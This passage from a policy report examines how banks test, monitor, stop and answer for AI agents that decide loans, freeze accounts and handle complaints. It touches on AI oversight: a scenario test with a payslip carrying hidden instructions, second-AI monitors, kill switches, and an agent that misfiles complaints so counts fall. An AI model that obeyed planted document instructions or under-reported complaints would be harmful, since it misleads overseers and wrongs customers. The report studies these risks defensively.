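**Scenario tests** give the agent cases designed to expose particular faults. For a loan agent, these could include an applicant with two employers, a payslip with hidden instructions, and a credit bureau that stops responding halfway through. Members of the AI Consortium also favoured wargaming, or simulating how things could go wrong. Such exercises can quickly reveal faults that would rarely turn up in a random sample. But the cases are deliberately unusual, so the share the agent passes doesn't measure its error rate on ordinary applicants.

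In **shadow running**, the agent handles real applications, but its decisions have no effect. The bank compares its decisions with those made by the existing process. If the two disagree on 5% of 4,000 monthly applications, an underwriter has to examine only 200 cases, which takes about 33 hours. This is much less work than finding the right answer to every case, but it misses mistakes that the agent and the existing process share.

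Shadow running is also slow. At 4,000 applications a month, the bank would need seven and a half months to collect 30,000 cases, and the supplier might replace the language model before then. Shadow running can't fully test conversations either. If the agent would have asked an applicant for a tax return, for example, the bank can't know what the applicant would have sent.

A bank can limit an agent's actions without having to predict its behaviour. The AI Consortium's minutes describe "execution boundaries", which separate the language model's uncertain reasoning from the fixed software that carries out actions. For example, the agent could propose freezing an account, and ordinary software would block the freeze if the agent had already frozen 50 accounts that hour. The bank can test that software in the traditional way because it follows fixed rules. With this limit, a fault that staff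 notice within four hours can affect no more than 200 accounts.

A limit caps the damage but doesn't make the decisions right. All 200 freezes could be wrong, and a loan agent that refuses good applicants one at a time may never reach a limit. The bank therefore also needs to monitor the agent's decisions as it makes them.

Suppose 1% of an AI agent's refusals are normally wrong, and a faulty update raises that to 2%. A bank that re-examines a random sample of refusals each month, and raises an alarm if it finds unusually many errors, could easily miss the change if the sample is small.

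| Refusals checked each month | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 errors | 5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 16 errors | 5% | 84% |

With the smaller sample, the bank would more likely than not miss the fault in the first month. Faster signals, such as a sudden change in the approval rate for one kind of applicant, can help, though they don't prove the decisions are wrong. The PRA's slides suggest setting measurable triggers for a new validation in advance and keeping an approved fallback model ready in case performance drops too fast to repair.

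These methods work best together. A bank could use scenario tests to find obvious faults and shadow running to estimate a rough error rate, then start the agent on a small share of applications. It could raise the limits as evidence builds up and lower them after each material update. For a loan agent that makes a few thousand decisions a month, this seems more realistic than running 30,000 clean tests before launch.

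### Whether the US agencies were right to leave agents out

The argument for the exclusion is that the old methods are poorly suited to agents. Under SR 11-7, a cautious bank might have spent months documenting why a language model's design was theoretically sound, which even the model's developer can't fully explain. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the agencies as signalling that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but insists that banks must still address the risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

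Examiners also kept their powers. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June they were asking about AI in routine examinations. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

The OCC's framework for examiners now discusses how to adapt validation to an agent, so American Banker's objection that the agencies put nothing in the old framework's place is weaker than it was between April and November. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions adjusting the scope, frequency and independence of validation for systems that give varying answers or that suppliers update continuously, as well as monitoring in real time. But the OCC's framework sets no minimum number of tests, and a state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve can't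 assume that its examiners will ask the same questions.

The agencies had good reason to exclude agents from the detailed methods, but they could have kept applying the broader principles to them. Independent challenge, a complete inventory, analysis of overrides and a new validation after a material change all make sense for an agent, and none requires understanding how it works internally. The PRA has kept such principles in force for AI while telling firms where their usual methods fall short. Banks in Britain still have to work out the tests themselves, but a validator who wants to delay an agent's launch can cite a supervisory statement that applies to it.

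## Whether staff can step in, and whether the bank can run without its agents

A bank that can't fully test an agent before launch needs people who can correct it afterwards. They may have to overrule a single decision, such as an account freeze, which takes enough attentive reviewers. They may also have to switch off the whole agent, so the bank needs something else ready to do its work and keep serving customers.

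### How many reviewers a bank would need

The large bank in the earlier fraud example gets 10,899 alerts a day. At six minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 1,090 hours a day, or 156 people working seven hours each. Alerts arrive seven days a week, so if reviewers work five, the bank would have to employ about 218 of them, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

A large bank could afford this. At $60,000 a year per reviewer, it would cost about $36,000 a day, while the alerts prevent $180,000 of fraud. The bigger problem is that a customer at a till can't wait six minutes. For card payments, the bank would do better to ask the customer by text message and save its staff for account freezes. If 3% of the alerts led to a freeze, about 16 reviewers could handle those 327 cases at 20 minutes each.

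Reviewers also have to stay alert for rare mistakes. Suppose 98% of a loan agent's refusals are right and an underwriter checks 42 of them a day, so that on average fewer than one a day is wrong. An underwriter who upholds every refusal unread will be right about 98% of the time, and so will one who reads every file, catches half of the agent's errors and mistakenly overturns 1% of its correct refusals. The bank can't tell the two apart by their accuracy, but it can slip old cases with known errors into the queue and count how many each underwriter catches.

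### Whether reviewers correct an algorithm or follow it

Some of the best evidence comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI system decided every application without staff. The company then hired experienced loan officers to make the final decisions, with the AI making recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned.

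On average, the officers increased profits. The gain was larger when they recorded information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayments. The gain was smaller at peak hours and around national holidays, when the officers were probably tired. It was also smaller when they asked borrowers for facts the AI had already processed, which the researchers took as a sign of distrust.

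These officers typically spent about 30 minutes in an online meeting with each applicant, so they could learn things the AI didn't know. A reviewer who spends six minutes on an agent's summary learns much less. Holding such meetings for all 4,000 monthly applications in the earlier loan example would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 14 full-time underwriters. The study also covered only approved loans, so it can't show how many good applicants the company turned away.

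In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan evaluators working with an accurate algorithm wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The gains came from a small number of cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent, and decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. When evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons, they chose better cases to override but didn't override it much more often.

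That finding may not carry over to AI agents, whose stated reasons can be consistent without being the real ones.

Other lending studies also suggest that people help in some conditions and not in others. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders that used a machine-generated risk model to decide how much credit to give business customers. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders with more freedom to depart from the model reduced their credit risk more. But they also cite a study of car loans in which automated underwriting outperformed human underwriting, partly because human underwriters underpriced loans to win business.

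Reviewers seem less dependable at catching discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each banker chose between two loan applicants 12 times and was paid whatever one of the chosen applicants had repaid in an earlier game. Some bankers decided alone, while others got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

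The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but they were still as likely to follow it as the fair one. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because participants could override it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. Only a few euros were at stake and nobody was really refused a loan, so bankers might take more care at work, though pressure from managers to clear the queue might make them take less.

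The result isn't universal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters partly corrected a gender bias in an AI system's recommendations.

AI can also help people check facts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt collection cases met legal requirements. With AI help, their accuracy in checking the last payment date and the time limit for suing rose from 78% to 88%, but it barely changed on some other requirements. When the AI was wrong, reviewers who used it tended to do slightly worse than those who didn't.

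Better AI could make this problem worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people put in less effort as the AI improves. In his experiment with 181 recruiters, those who had the more accurate AI judged applications less accurately than those who had the less accurate one. A bank's reviewers might therefore add least when its agent makes the fewest mistakes, which is also when the bank is most tempted to stop checking on the reviewers.

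### Approval, monitoring or a second AI

The case for a human in the loop is strongest when a decision can do serious harm and can wait. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests one where accuracy matters more than speed. Freezing a customer's whole account for a week can do serious harm, but the decision can wait if the bank can hold the one suspicious payment in the meantime.

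A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will miss that the agent misread a payslip, because the summary presents the wrong income as fact. Approval also works best for a single output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual forms of human oversight were designed for classifiers, which produce one result. An agent may take dozens of steps before it recommends anything, so the bank has to choose which steps need approval.

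With a human on the loop, a few people can oversee thousands of decisions, but the FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as banks use more agents. Many banks would instead have the agent refer cases to staff when its confidence is low. If those cases contain 60% of the agent's errors, staff never see the other 40%, which the agent made confidently.

A second AI can read every case. The loan agent in the earlier example refuses 1,500 applicants a month, 30 of them wrongly. Suppose a checking model flags 75 refusals, including 21 of the wrong ones. An underwriter can examine those 75 in 12.5 hours, and more than one in four will be wrong, compared with one in 50 of all refusals. That should help with the attention problem as well as the workload. The bank will miss the other nine errors unless it also checks a random sample of the refusals the model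 didn't flag.

GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* objects that having AI monitor AI does not establish who authorised an action. It proposes that a separate system, controlled by the bank, authorise each important action beforehand. GOLDAi's founder has a prototype and a pending patent for such a system, so the company has a commercial interest in the proposal. The distinction between monitoring and authorising is still useful, although a correctly authorised refusal can still be based on an incorrect income figure.

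| Arrangement | Best suited to | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision | Serious decisions that can wait | Errors hidden in the agent's summary; anything a tired reviewer waves through |
| Staff monitor and can stop the agent | Large numbers of small, reversible decisions | Individual errors; confident mistakes |
| A second AI checks every decision | Sorting cases for staff to review | Mistakes both systems make |

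### Stopping the agent

A bank may have to stop an agent because the supplier of the agent's language model has an outage, or withdraws or changes the model. An unannounced change may not be obvious, and the FSB warns that going back to the earlier version can be difficult or impossible.

The first step is to suspend the agent. The FSB describes "kill switches" that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to staff. At all hours, someone on duty needs the authority to use one without waiting for a committee. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. It may have frozen an account without yet telling the customer, so the bank also needs a list of unfinished cases and someone to work through them.

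Next, the bank needs fallback rules, which will differ by type of decision. If the large bank's fraud system failed and the bank let every card payment through, it would lose $200,000 a day to fraud instead of $20,000, and more once criminals noticed. If it stopped every payment instead, 10 million would fail. A simple temporary rule, such as asking customers to confirm purchases above a certain amount, would be better than either.

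Loan decisions can wait a little. Suppose the loan agent handles 200 applications each working day. With the agent off, the bank's old scorecard decides 70% of them and refers the other 60 to underwriters, who need 30 minutes for each. That is 30 hours of work a day, enough for just over four underwriters. If the bank has two, they can decide 28 cases a day, and after ten working days 320 applicants are waiting.

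Recovery can take more staff time than the outage did. If a faulty update went unnoticed for three weeks, the agent would have refused about 1,100 people. Staff would need more than 180 hours to re-examine those cases at ten minutes each, on top of clearing the backlog. The bank also has to test the agent again before turning it back on.

### A bank that never had the staff

A conventional bank that automates its lending can fall back on its underwriters until they leave or get out of practice. An AI-native bank may never have employed any. It could hire some, as the Chinese lender did, but that lender had planned the change. If a supplier that many banks use failed suddenly, those banks would all be looking for underwriters at the same time.

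A new bank can fairly safely stop making new loans for a few weeks. It would lose income and annoy applicants, but they could borrow elsewhere. It can't stop processing payments or leave customers locked out of their accounts, so the number of staff it needs depends mostly on how many frozen accounts and urgent problems people would have to handle without the agent.

Those staff need practice. If the bank sent a random 5% of its 4,000 monthly applications to underwriters, they would decide 200 cases every month, which would take about 100 hours. That would keep someone competent to lead an underwriting department, though it isn't enough work for a whole one. The bank could also compare the underwriters' decisions with the agent's.

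A bank can use a second AI supplier as a backup, but this gives less protection if both suppliers depend on the same cloud company. If each supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and the two fail independently, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If both run on one cloud company's computers, a ten-hour outage at that company takes out both for ten hours. The bank also has to test its agent on the second model beforehand, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

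### What DORA requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes much of this a legal duty. Banks must write and test plans for keeping their services running, report major technology incidents and keep a register of their technology contracts. If an outside service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a tested exit plan, which may involve moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house.

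RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that DORA covers outside suppliers of software, cloud computing and data analytics. A bank that rents a language model for its loan agent therefore can't treat the contract as outside the rules. DORA doesn't require the fallback to involve people. An AI-native bank could rely on a second model, but it would have to show that the switch works.

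DORA also lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, oversee critical technology suppliers directly. They used data from financial firms' registers to choose the first suppliers (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 they chose include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was among them.

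Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) notes that some suppliers left off the list could arguably have met the criteria, and that a global outage on the day of publication showed how much depends on companies further down the supply chain. An AI developer can be one of these companies, because a bank that rents a model through a cloud company contracts with the cloud company. This may make the developer look less important than it is.

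Designated suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The European authorities planned to start in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per supplier. They can make recommendations to a supplier, and as a last resort national authorities can require banks to suspend their use of its service. A bank with no fallback would then face an outage that it should have planned for.

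### Britain's critical third parties

British banks have a similar duty to keep important services running through severe disruption. A separate regime covers suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates these suppliers as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them together. The suppliers must manage risks to their services and submit annual self-assessments (Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026)).

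The Treasury designated companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups as critical third parties from July 13, 2026. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Financial News' *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their clouds, but the oversight covers only specific systemic services, so designation doesn't necessarily bring those models under supervision.

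In its January report, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury has so far designated the cloud companies. It can add AI developers later because the law sets no limit on the number of designations, though it expects the total to stay small.

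### Many banks, few AI suppliers

UK financial firms are quickly becoming more dependent on third-party AI, a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA shows. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Financial News, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Dependence on critical third parties is a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

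The FSB warned in June that a few companies dominate several layers of the AI supply chain, including cloud services, hardware and the underlying models. It suggests that banks map their exposure, plan for a supplier's failure and hold joint exercises with suppliers, but it can't require them to. A bank can do little about the concentration, since switching suppliers leaves the industry just as dependent on a handful of them.

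Supervisors have since become more worried. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they used Chinese-developed technology. A bank could lose a model at short notice if a government banned such technology.

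Most concern about shared suppliers is about outages and cyberattacks, but they can also hurt customers when their systems are working normally. A customer wrongly refused by one bank can usually try another. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 2% of good applicants, and their errors are unrelated, all three will refuse only eight good applicants in a million. If they all use the same agent and it makes the same mistakes at each lender, they could all refuse as many as 20,000 in a million. The British regime for critical third parties deals with resilience, so a supplier could comply fully even if every bank using its model wrongly refused the same people.

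## Whether complaints find and correct the errors

If several banks rent the same agent and it wrongly refuses the same people, those people can at least complain. A successful complaint gets the customer redress and also alerts the bank and its supervisor to a problem, as complaints did at Wells Fargo. But most people whom an agent wrongs never complain, so a bank that corrects only the cases customers report will miss most of its agent's errors.

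### How long a complaint takes

The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* normally give a British bank eight weeks to send a final response to a complaint, or 15 business days (35 in exceptional circumstances) if the complaint is about payments or electronic money. A customer who is still unhappy can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up as a free alternative to the courts. The ombudsman's *Time limits for businesses* gives them six months from the final response to do so. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the bank must comply if the customer accepts the decision.

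These limits are too long for a customer whose account is frozen. A bank could take three weeks to answer and still meet the shorter deadline, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. The ombudsman closed only 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, according to *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026).

In the United States, the procedure depends on the product. Regulation E covers errors in electronic payments, and *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out its deadlines. The customer has 60 days from the statement that first shows the error to report it, in writing or by phone. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. If it credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime, it can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments, including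 debit card purchases in shops. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. The bank must also check relevant information in its own records, which Bank of America's fraud filter failed to do.

Examiners have found that some banks ran past the ten days without crediting the money, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* describes. The procedure also covers only listed errors, which include a thief's withdrawal and a transfer of the wrong amount, but not a legitimate payment that an agent blocked, a frozen account or a refused loan.

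An American with one of those problems can complain to the bank and then to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to companies but doesn't decide who is right. Its system is under strain as complaints about credit reports have risen from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The CFPB attributes the rise to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools, among other causes. Credit report complaints made up 88% of all its complaints in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. That leaves roughly 700,000 about everything else, including bank accounts and loans.

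The CFPB has responded by making it harder to complain. Since February 2026, people have had to click through three extra pages about credit report disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, points out that the pages appear even if the complaint is about a mortgage. In June, the CFPB announced further changes, including two-factor authentication. It admitted that it couldn't rely on its complaint data to show what was happening in the market until it had fixed these problems.

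Not all of these complaints are spam, though. The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a correction or other non-monetary relief, about two in five of those they received. The CFPB cautions that companies used that category inconsistently, so nobody knows how many of the complaints were justified. If the new barriers deter people with genuine problems, state authorities will lose information too. In a February 2026 statement, Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America called the complaints a "critical early warning system" for those authorities.

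In Singapore, a customer complains to the bank first and can then go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre (FIDReC) within six months of the bank's final reply. MoneySense's *Resolving a dispute with a financial institution* explains that MAS can't order a bank to compensate anyone. FIDReC tries mediation and then adjudication, for claims of up to S$150,000. More than 80% of cases settle at mediation and at least 85% finish within six months, according to a speech carried by Mondo Visione. This helps the customers involved, but other customers of the same bank learn very little from a private settlement.

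Hong Kong's equivalent, the Financial Dispute Resolution Centre (FDRC), takes only disputes "of monetary nature", according to its 2026 leaflet. An applicant who was wrongly refused a loan and went without it could find it hard to put a figure on the loss.

| Type of complaint | Time the bank has | Customer's next step |
|---|---|---|
| UK, most products | 8 weeks | Ombudsman, within 6 months of the final response |
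| UK, payments and electronic money | 15 business days, exceptionally 35 | Ombudsman, within 6 months of the final response |
| US, payment errors under Regulation E | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 calendar days if it credits the money first | CFPB or a court |
| Singapore | No fixed limit, but MAS expects a prompt answer | FIDReC, within 6 months of the final reply |
| Hong Kong | 60 days before the customer can go further without a reply | FDRC, within 24 months of learning of the loss |

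### Why complaints undercount

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Each gets an ordinary letter, and most assume that the bank is right. If one in five suspects an error and one in ten of those complains, the bank receives

10,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 200 complaints

or 2% of the errors. The number shrinks again at each later stage. British firms upheld 55.5% of complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m*. At that rate the bank would uphold 111 of the 200 and reject the other 89, even though all of these customers are right.

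The ombudsman received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026 (Panayi, 2026, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*). That is about one for every seven or eight complaints that firms reject in six months, so about 12 of the 89 customers would reach it. Excluding complaints about car finance commission, it upholds about 30% of cases, so three or four of the 12 would win. These averages include many unfounded complaints, so customers with a good case should do better. Even so, a supervisor relying on the ombudsman's figures would see about 12 cases out of 10,000.

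The cost to the bank shrinks in the same way. The average redress for an upheld complaint was £215. Paying that to 111 people would cost the bank about £24,000, or £2.39 for each of the 10,000 people it had wronged. Compensating all 10,000 at the same rate would cost £2.15 million. The bank therefore has a strong financial reason to handle complaints one at a time.

At a smaller scale, complaints are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. The loan agent in the earlier example wrongly refuses 30 people a month, so at a 2% complaint rate the bank would hear from about seven of them a year. If a faulty update doubled the errors, the bank would hear from about 14, and the difference would take many months to notice.

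Complaints also undercount wrongly refused loans more than wrongly frozen accounts, because wrong refusals are harder to notice. A bank that ranks its agents by complaints will therefore worry about the fraud agent and neglect the loan agent. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, but this means little, because customers complain about a refusal or a freeze and usually can't tell what made the decision.

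### From one complaint to everyone affected

The remedy is root-cause analysis, in which the bank asks why the error happened and who else it affected. The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require British banks to take reasonable steps to identify and fix recurring problems when they handle complaints. For customers who haven't complained, there is only guidance that a bank should consider whether they have lost out, and whether to contact them and offer redress.

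Suppose an applicant complains that the agent counted only one of her two payslips. A reviewer confirms this from the log and traces the fault to an update in March. The bank then finds the 9,000 people it has refused since March who sent more than one payslip. It runs their applications through a corrected agent, which decides 2,600 of them differently. Underwriters check those at ten minutes each, which takes about 430 hours. From one complaint, the bank has corrected 2,600 errors, 13 times as many as it would have corrected by handling all 200 complaints separately.

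A bank could run this search automatically whenever it upholds a complaint about an agent. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. If the bank looks only for people with two payslips from the same two employers, it will find almost nobody, but if it reopens every refusal, it will need a large team of underwriters. The feature that led the agent to make the error may also be something no database records, such as the layout of a document. The search also depends on the bank asking why the error happened, so it won't start if the bank just closes the first complaint with an apology and £50.

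Regulation E gives American banks less reason to look for errors themselves, because its procedure begins only when a customer reports one. Benton suggests that banks check a sample of denied claims to see whether staff looked at all the relevant records. That would find wrongly rejected complaints, but not errors that customers never reported.

### What the ombudsman can put right

The British ombudsman generally accepts that a bank may freeze an account while it checks for fraud or money laundering, since the law requires such checks. Disputes are usually about whether the bank had proper grounds and how long it took. If the bank caused an avoidable delay, the usual remedy is interest on the money the customer couldn't reach, plus compensation for distress and inconvenience.

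Interest on the frozen money comes to very little. If a bank took 21 days over checks that needed five, a customer with £2,400 in the account would get £8.42 for the extra 16 days, even at 8% a year. Nearly all of the redress therefore depends on how well the customer can show the harm they suffered from the freeze.

When a bank refuses a loan, the ombudsman generally treats the decision as a matter for the bank's commercial judgement. It can still find that the bank treated the applicant unfairly, for instance by using wrong information. The bank may then have to correct its records, reassess the application and pay compensation for the trouble caused, but the applicant doesn't automatically get the loan.

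None of this reasoning depends on whether software made the decision, which is consistent with the view that existing rules are enough. The difficulty is evidence, because an ombudsman can ask an underwriter why she refused a loan but needs an agent's records to find out why it refused one. The service has asked the FCA to make firms give it and the customer a clear account of how AI contributed to an outcome. Guidance that the FCA added to its *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* in March 2026 helps a little, because full cooperation now includes complying with the ombudsman's directions on evidence.

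The government wants the ombudsman and the FCA to publish regular reports on how the ombudsman treats particular types of complaint, according to *Consultation Response FOS Reform* (2026). A report on automated refusals would let banks correct similar cases without waiting for each customer to win a complaint.

### When software answers the complaint

Banks put chatbots between customers and staff well before they had AI agents. In June 2023, the CFPB reported that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and that about 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Customers described getting stuck in repetitive exchanges without reaching a person. The CFPB warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a payment. Many of those chatbots followed simple scripts, and current language models understand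 customers far better.

Suppose 200 customers tell a bank's agent that it has wrongly refused them, and the agent treats 60 of those messages as general enquiries. The bank records 140 complaints, 30% fewer than it received, and its managers see this as an improvement. The legal risk remains, because deadlines run from when the bank receives a complaint, however its software classifies the message. Under FCA guidance, banks should accept complaints by any reasonable means.

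Replacing staff can also go wrong simply because the bank still needs them. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said a new voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, and planned to drop 45 customer service jobs. The staff union reported that calls were rising, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it hadn't assessed them properly.

By 2026, British firms were increasingly using AI to sort complaints and gauge customers' mood. The ombudsman accepts that this can speed up replies but warns that rigid or opaque systems may filter out complex cases and unusual vulnerabilities. It wants firms to show that their sorting finds vulnerable customers, and it wants customers to know they can ask for a person to review the outcome.

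Customers also use AI. The ombudsman estimated from a small early sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. It sees benefits for people who struggle to write or face a language barrier. But some submissions cite laws and past decisions that don't exist, and professional representatives have sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight. Buck (2026), chief executive of the financial firm GSI Group, makes a similar criticism in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*. The ombudsman's evidence is more persuasive than Buck's, because firms naturally dislike complaints that take more work to answer than to write, while the ombudsman has no stake in the outcome of a case.

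Research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, found that AI was more likely to put people off complaining, according to *LeO* (Rose, 2026). That saves everyone time when a complaint is hopeless, but in banking it could also hide errors, because a customer's AI assistant usually sees only the refusal letter, which looks reasonable even if it is based on a misread payslip. AI could instead reduce the undercount by making complaints easier. If it doubled the share of suspicious customers who complain, the bank in the example would receive 400 complaints instead of 200.

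### The banks' case for reading every complaint

Banks can argue that AI would find causes sooner than staff do. Suppose 30 employees each handle 30 complaints a week. Normally three of the 900 complaints come from seasonal workers refused a loan, but after a faulty update 12 do. Most employees would see one of these or none, and would file it under "loan declined". Software that reads all 900 could group the 12 together in the first week. If such complaints arrive independently, chance would produce 12 or more in only about one week in 14,000. A bank that tracked 500 such patterns would get only about two false alarms a year.

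This argument is good, and the arithmetic supports it at a large bank. The ombudsman's evidence shows only that AI speeds up replies. A bank could show that the software also speeds up the tracing of faults by publishing how long this took before and after it introduced the software. The bank still needs to re-examine a random sample of refusals, because the software can't find patterns in errors that nobody complains about.

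### Whether a model can review its own decision

A bank might let an agent decide complaints, including complaints about decisions made by the same language model. FCA rules require a bank to investigate complaints "competently, diligently and impartially", and to obtain more information where necessary, but they don't specify who or what must investigate. Where the law gives a customer the right to human intervention, as it often does for automated credit decisions, an agent can prepare the review but a person has to carry it out.

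Suppose 100 wrongly refused applicants complain. In 30 cases the agent made a random error and would get the answer right nine times out of ten if it tried again. In the other 70 it misreads the document every time. If the same model reviews the same files, it will correct about 27 of the first group and none of the second. The remaining 73 customers will get a letter saying the bank has reviewed its decision and found it correct, which may well discourage them from going to the ombudsman.

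A different model would help with mistakes that the two models don't share. New information may help more. If the applicant explains that she has two jobs, even the original model might find the second payslip, provided it rereads the documents instead of relying on its earlier summary.

The bank could reasonably let an agent uphold complaints alone, up to a modest amount to limit fraud, and require a person to approve every rejection. At the average British rejection rate, 200 complaints would produce 89 rejections, which would take about 45 hours to review at half an hour each. The reviewer should read the applicant's documents before seeing either of the agent's answers.

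## Who answers for a failed decision

A reviewer who reads the applicant's documents may find the payslip the agent missed, but that doesn't settle who was at fault. In the earlier example, an agent wrongly refused 2,600 people after a March update because it counted only one of their two payslips. Suppose the bank is British and rents the agent from a supplier, which made the update without telling the bank.

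| Who | Part in the refusal | Who can act against them |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Refused a good applicant | The ombudsman, the FCA, the PRA and sometimes a court |
| The board | Didn't ask how often the agent was wrong | The FCA and PRA, mostly through the bank |
| The head of lending | Let the agent refuse people with too few checks | The FCA and PRA |
| The agent's owner, who looks after it day to day | Didn't notice the update | Mainly the bank, as employer |
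| The supplier | Changed the agent | Mainly the bank, under the contract |

The applicant can normally pursue only the bank, because she has no contract with the supplier and may not know the supplier exists. If the board held its yearly Consumer Duty review in February, it might not look at customers' outcomes again until 11 months after the update.

The agent's owner probably knows more about the agent than anyone else at the bank, but can't hire more reviewers. The FCA makes firms certify that whoever approves a trading algorithm is fit for the job. It doesn't single out the person who approves a lending agent, although a lending agent can do more harm to ordinary customers than a trading algorithm can.

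### Named executives in Britain

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because responsibility was spread across many committees. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, was designed to prevent this. The regulators receive a *statement of responsibilities* for each senior manager, which lists what that person is in charge of.

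Under the *duty of responsibility*, the regulators can punish a senior manager if the bank broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Reasonable steps are those that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulators have to prove the case. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements.

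The regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says responsibility will often fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But it doubts that the head of lending could avoid responsibility by pointing to either of them. The consultancy Grant Thornton, in its briefing *Mills Review*, expects that most if not all senior managers will need AI duties written into their statements of responsibilities.

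Those statements can still leave gaps. If the head of lending answers for refusals and the chief operations officer answers for suppliers, each could think it was the other's job to check whether a supplier's update had changed who gets refused. The bank should assign that check to one of them in writing.

### Reasonable steps when nobody can predict the agent

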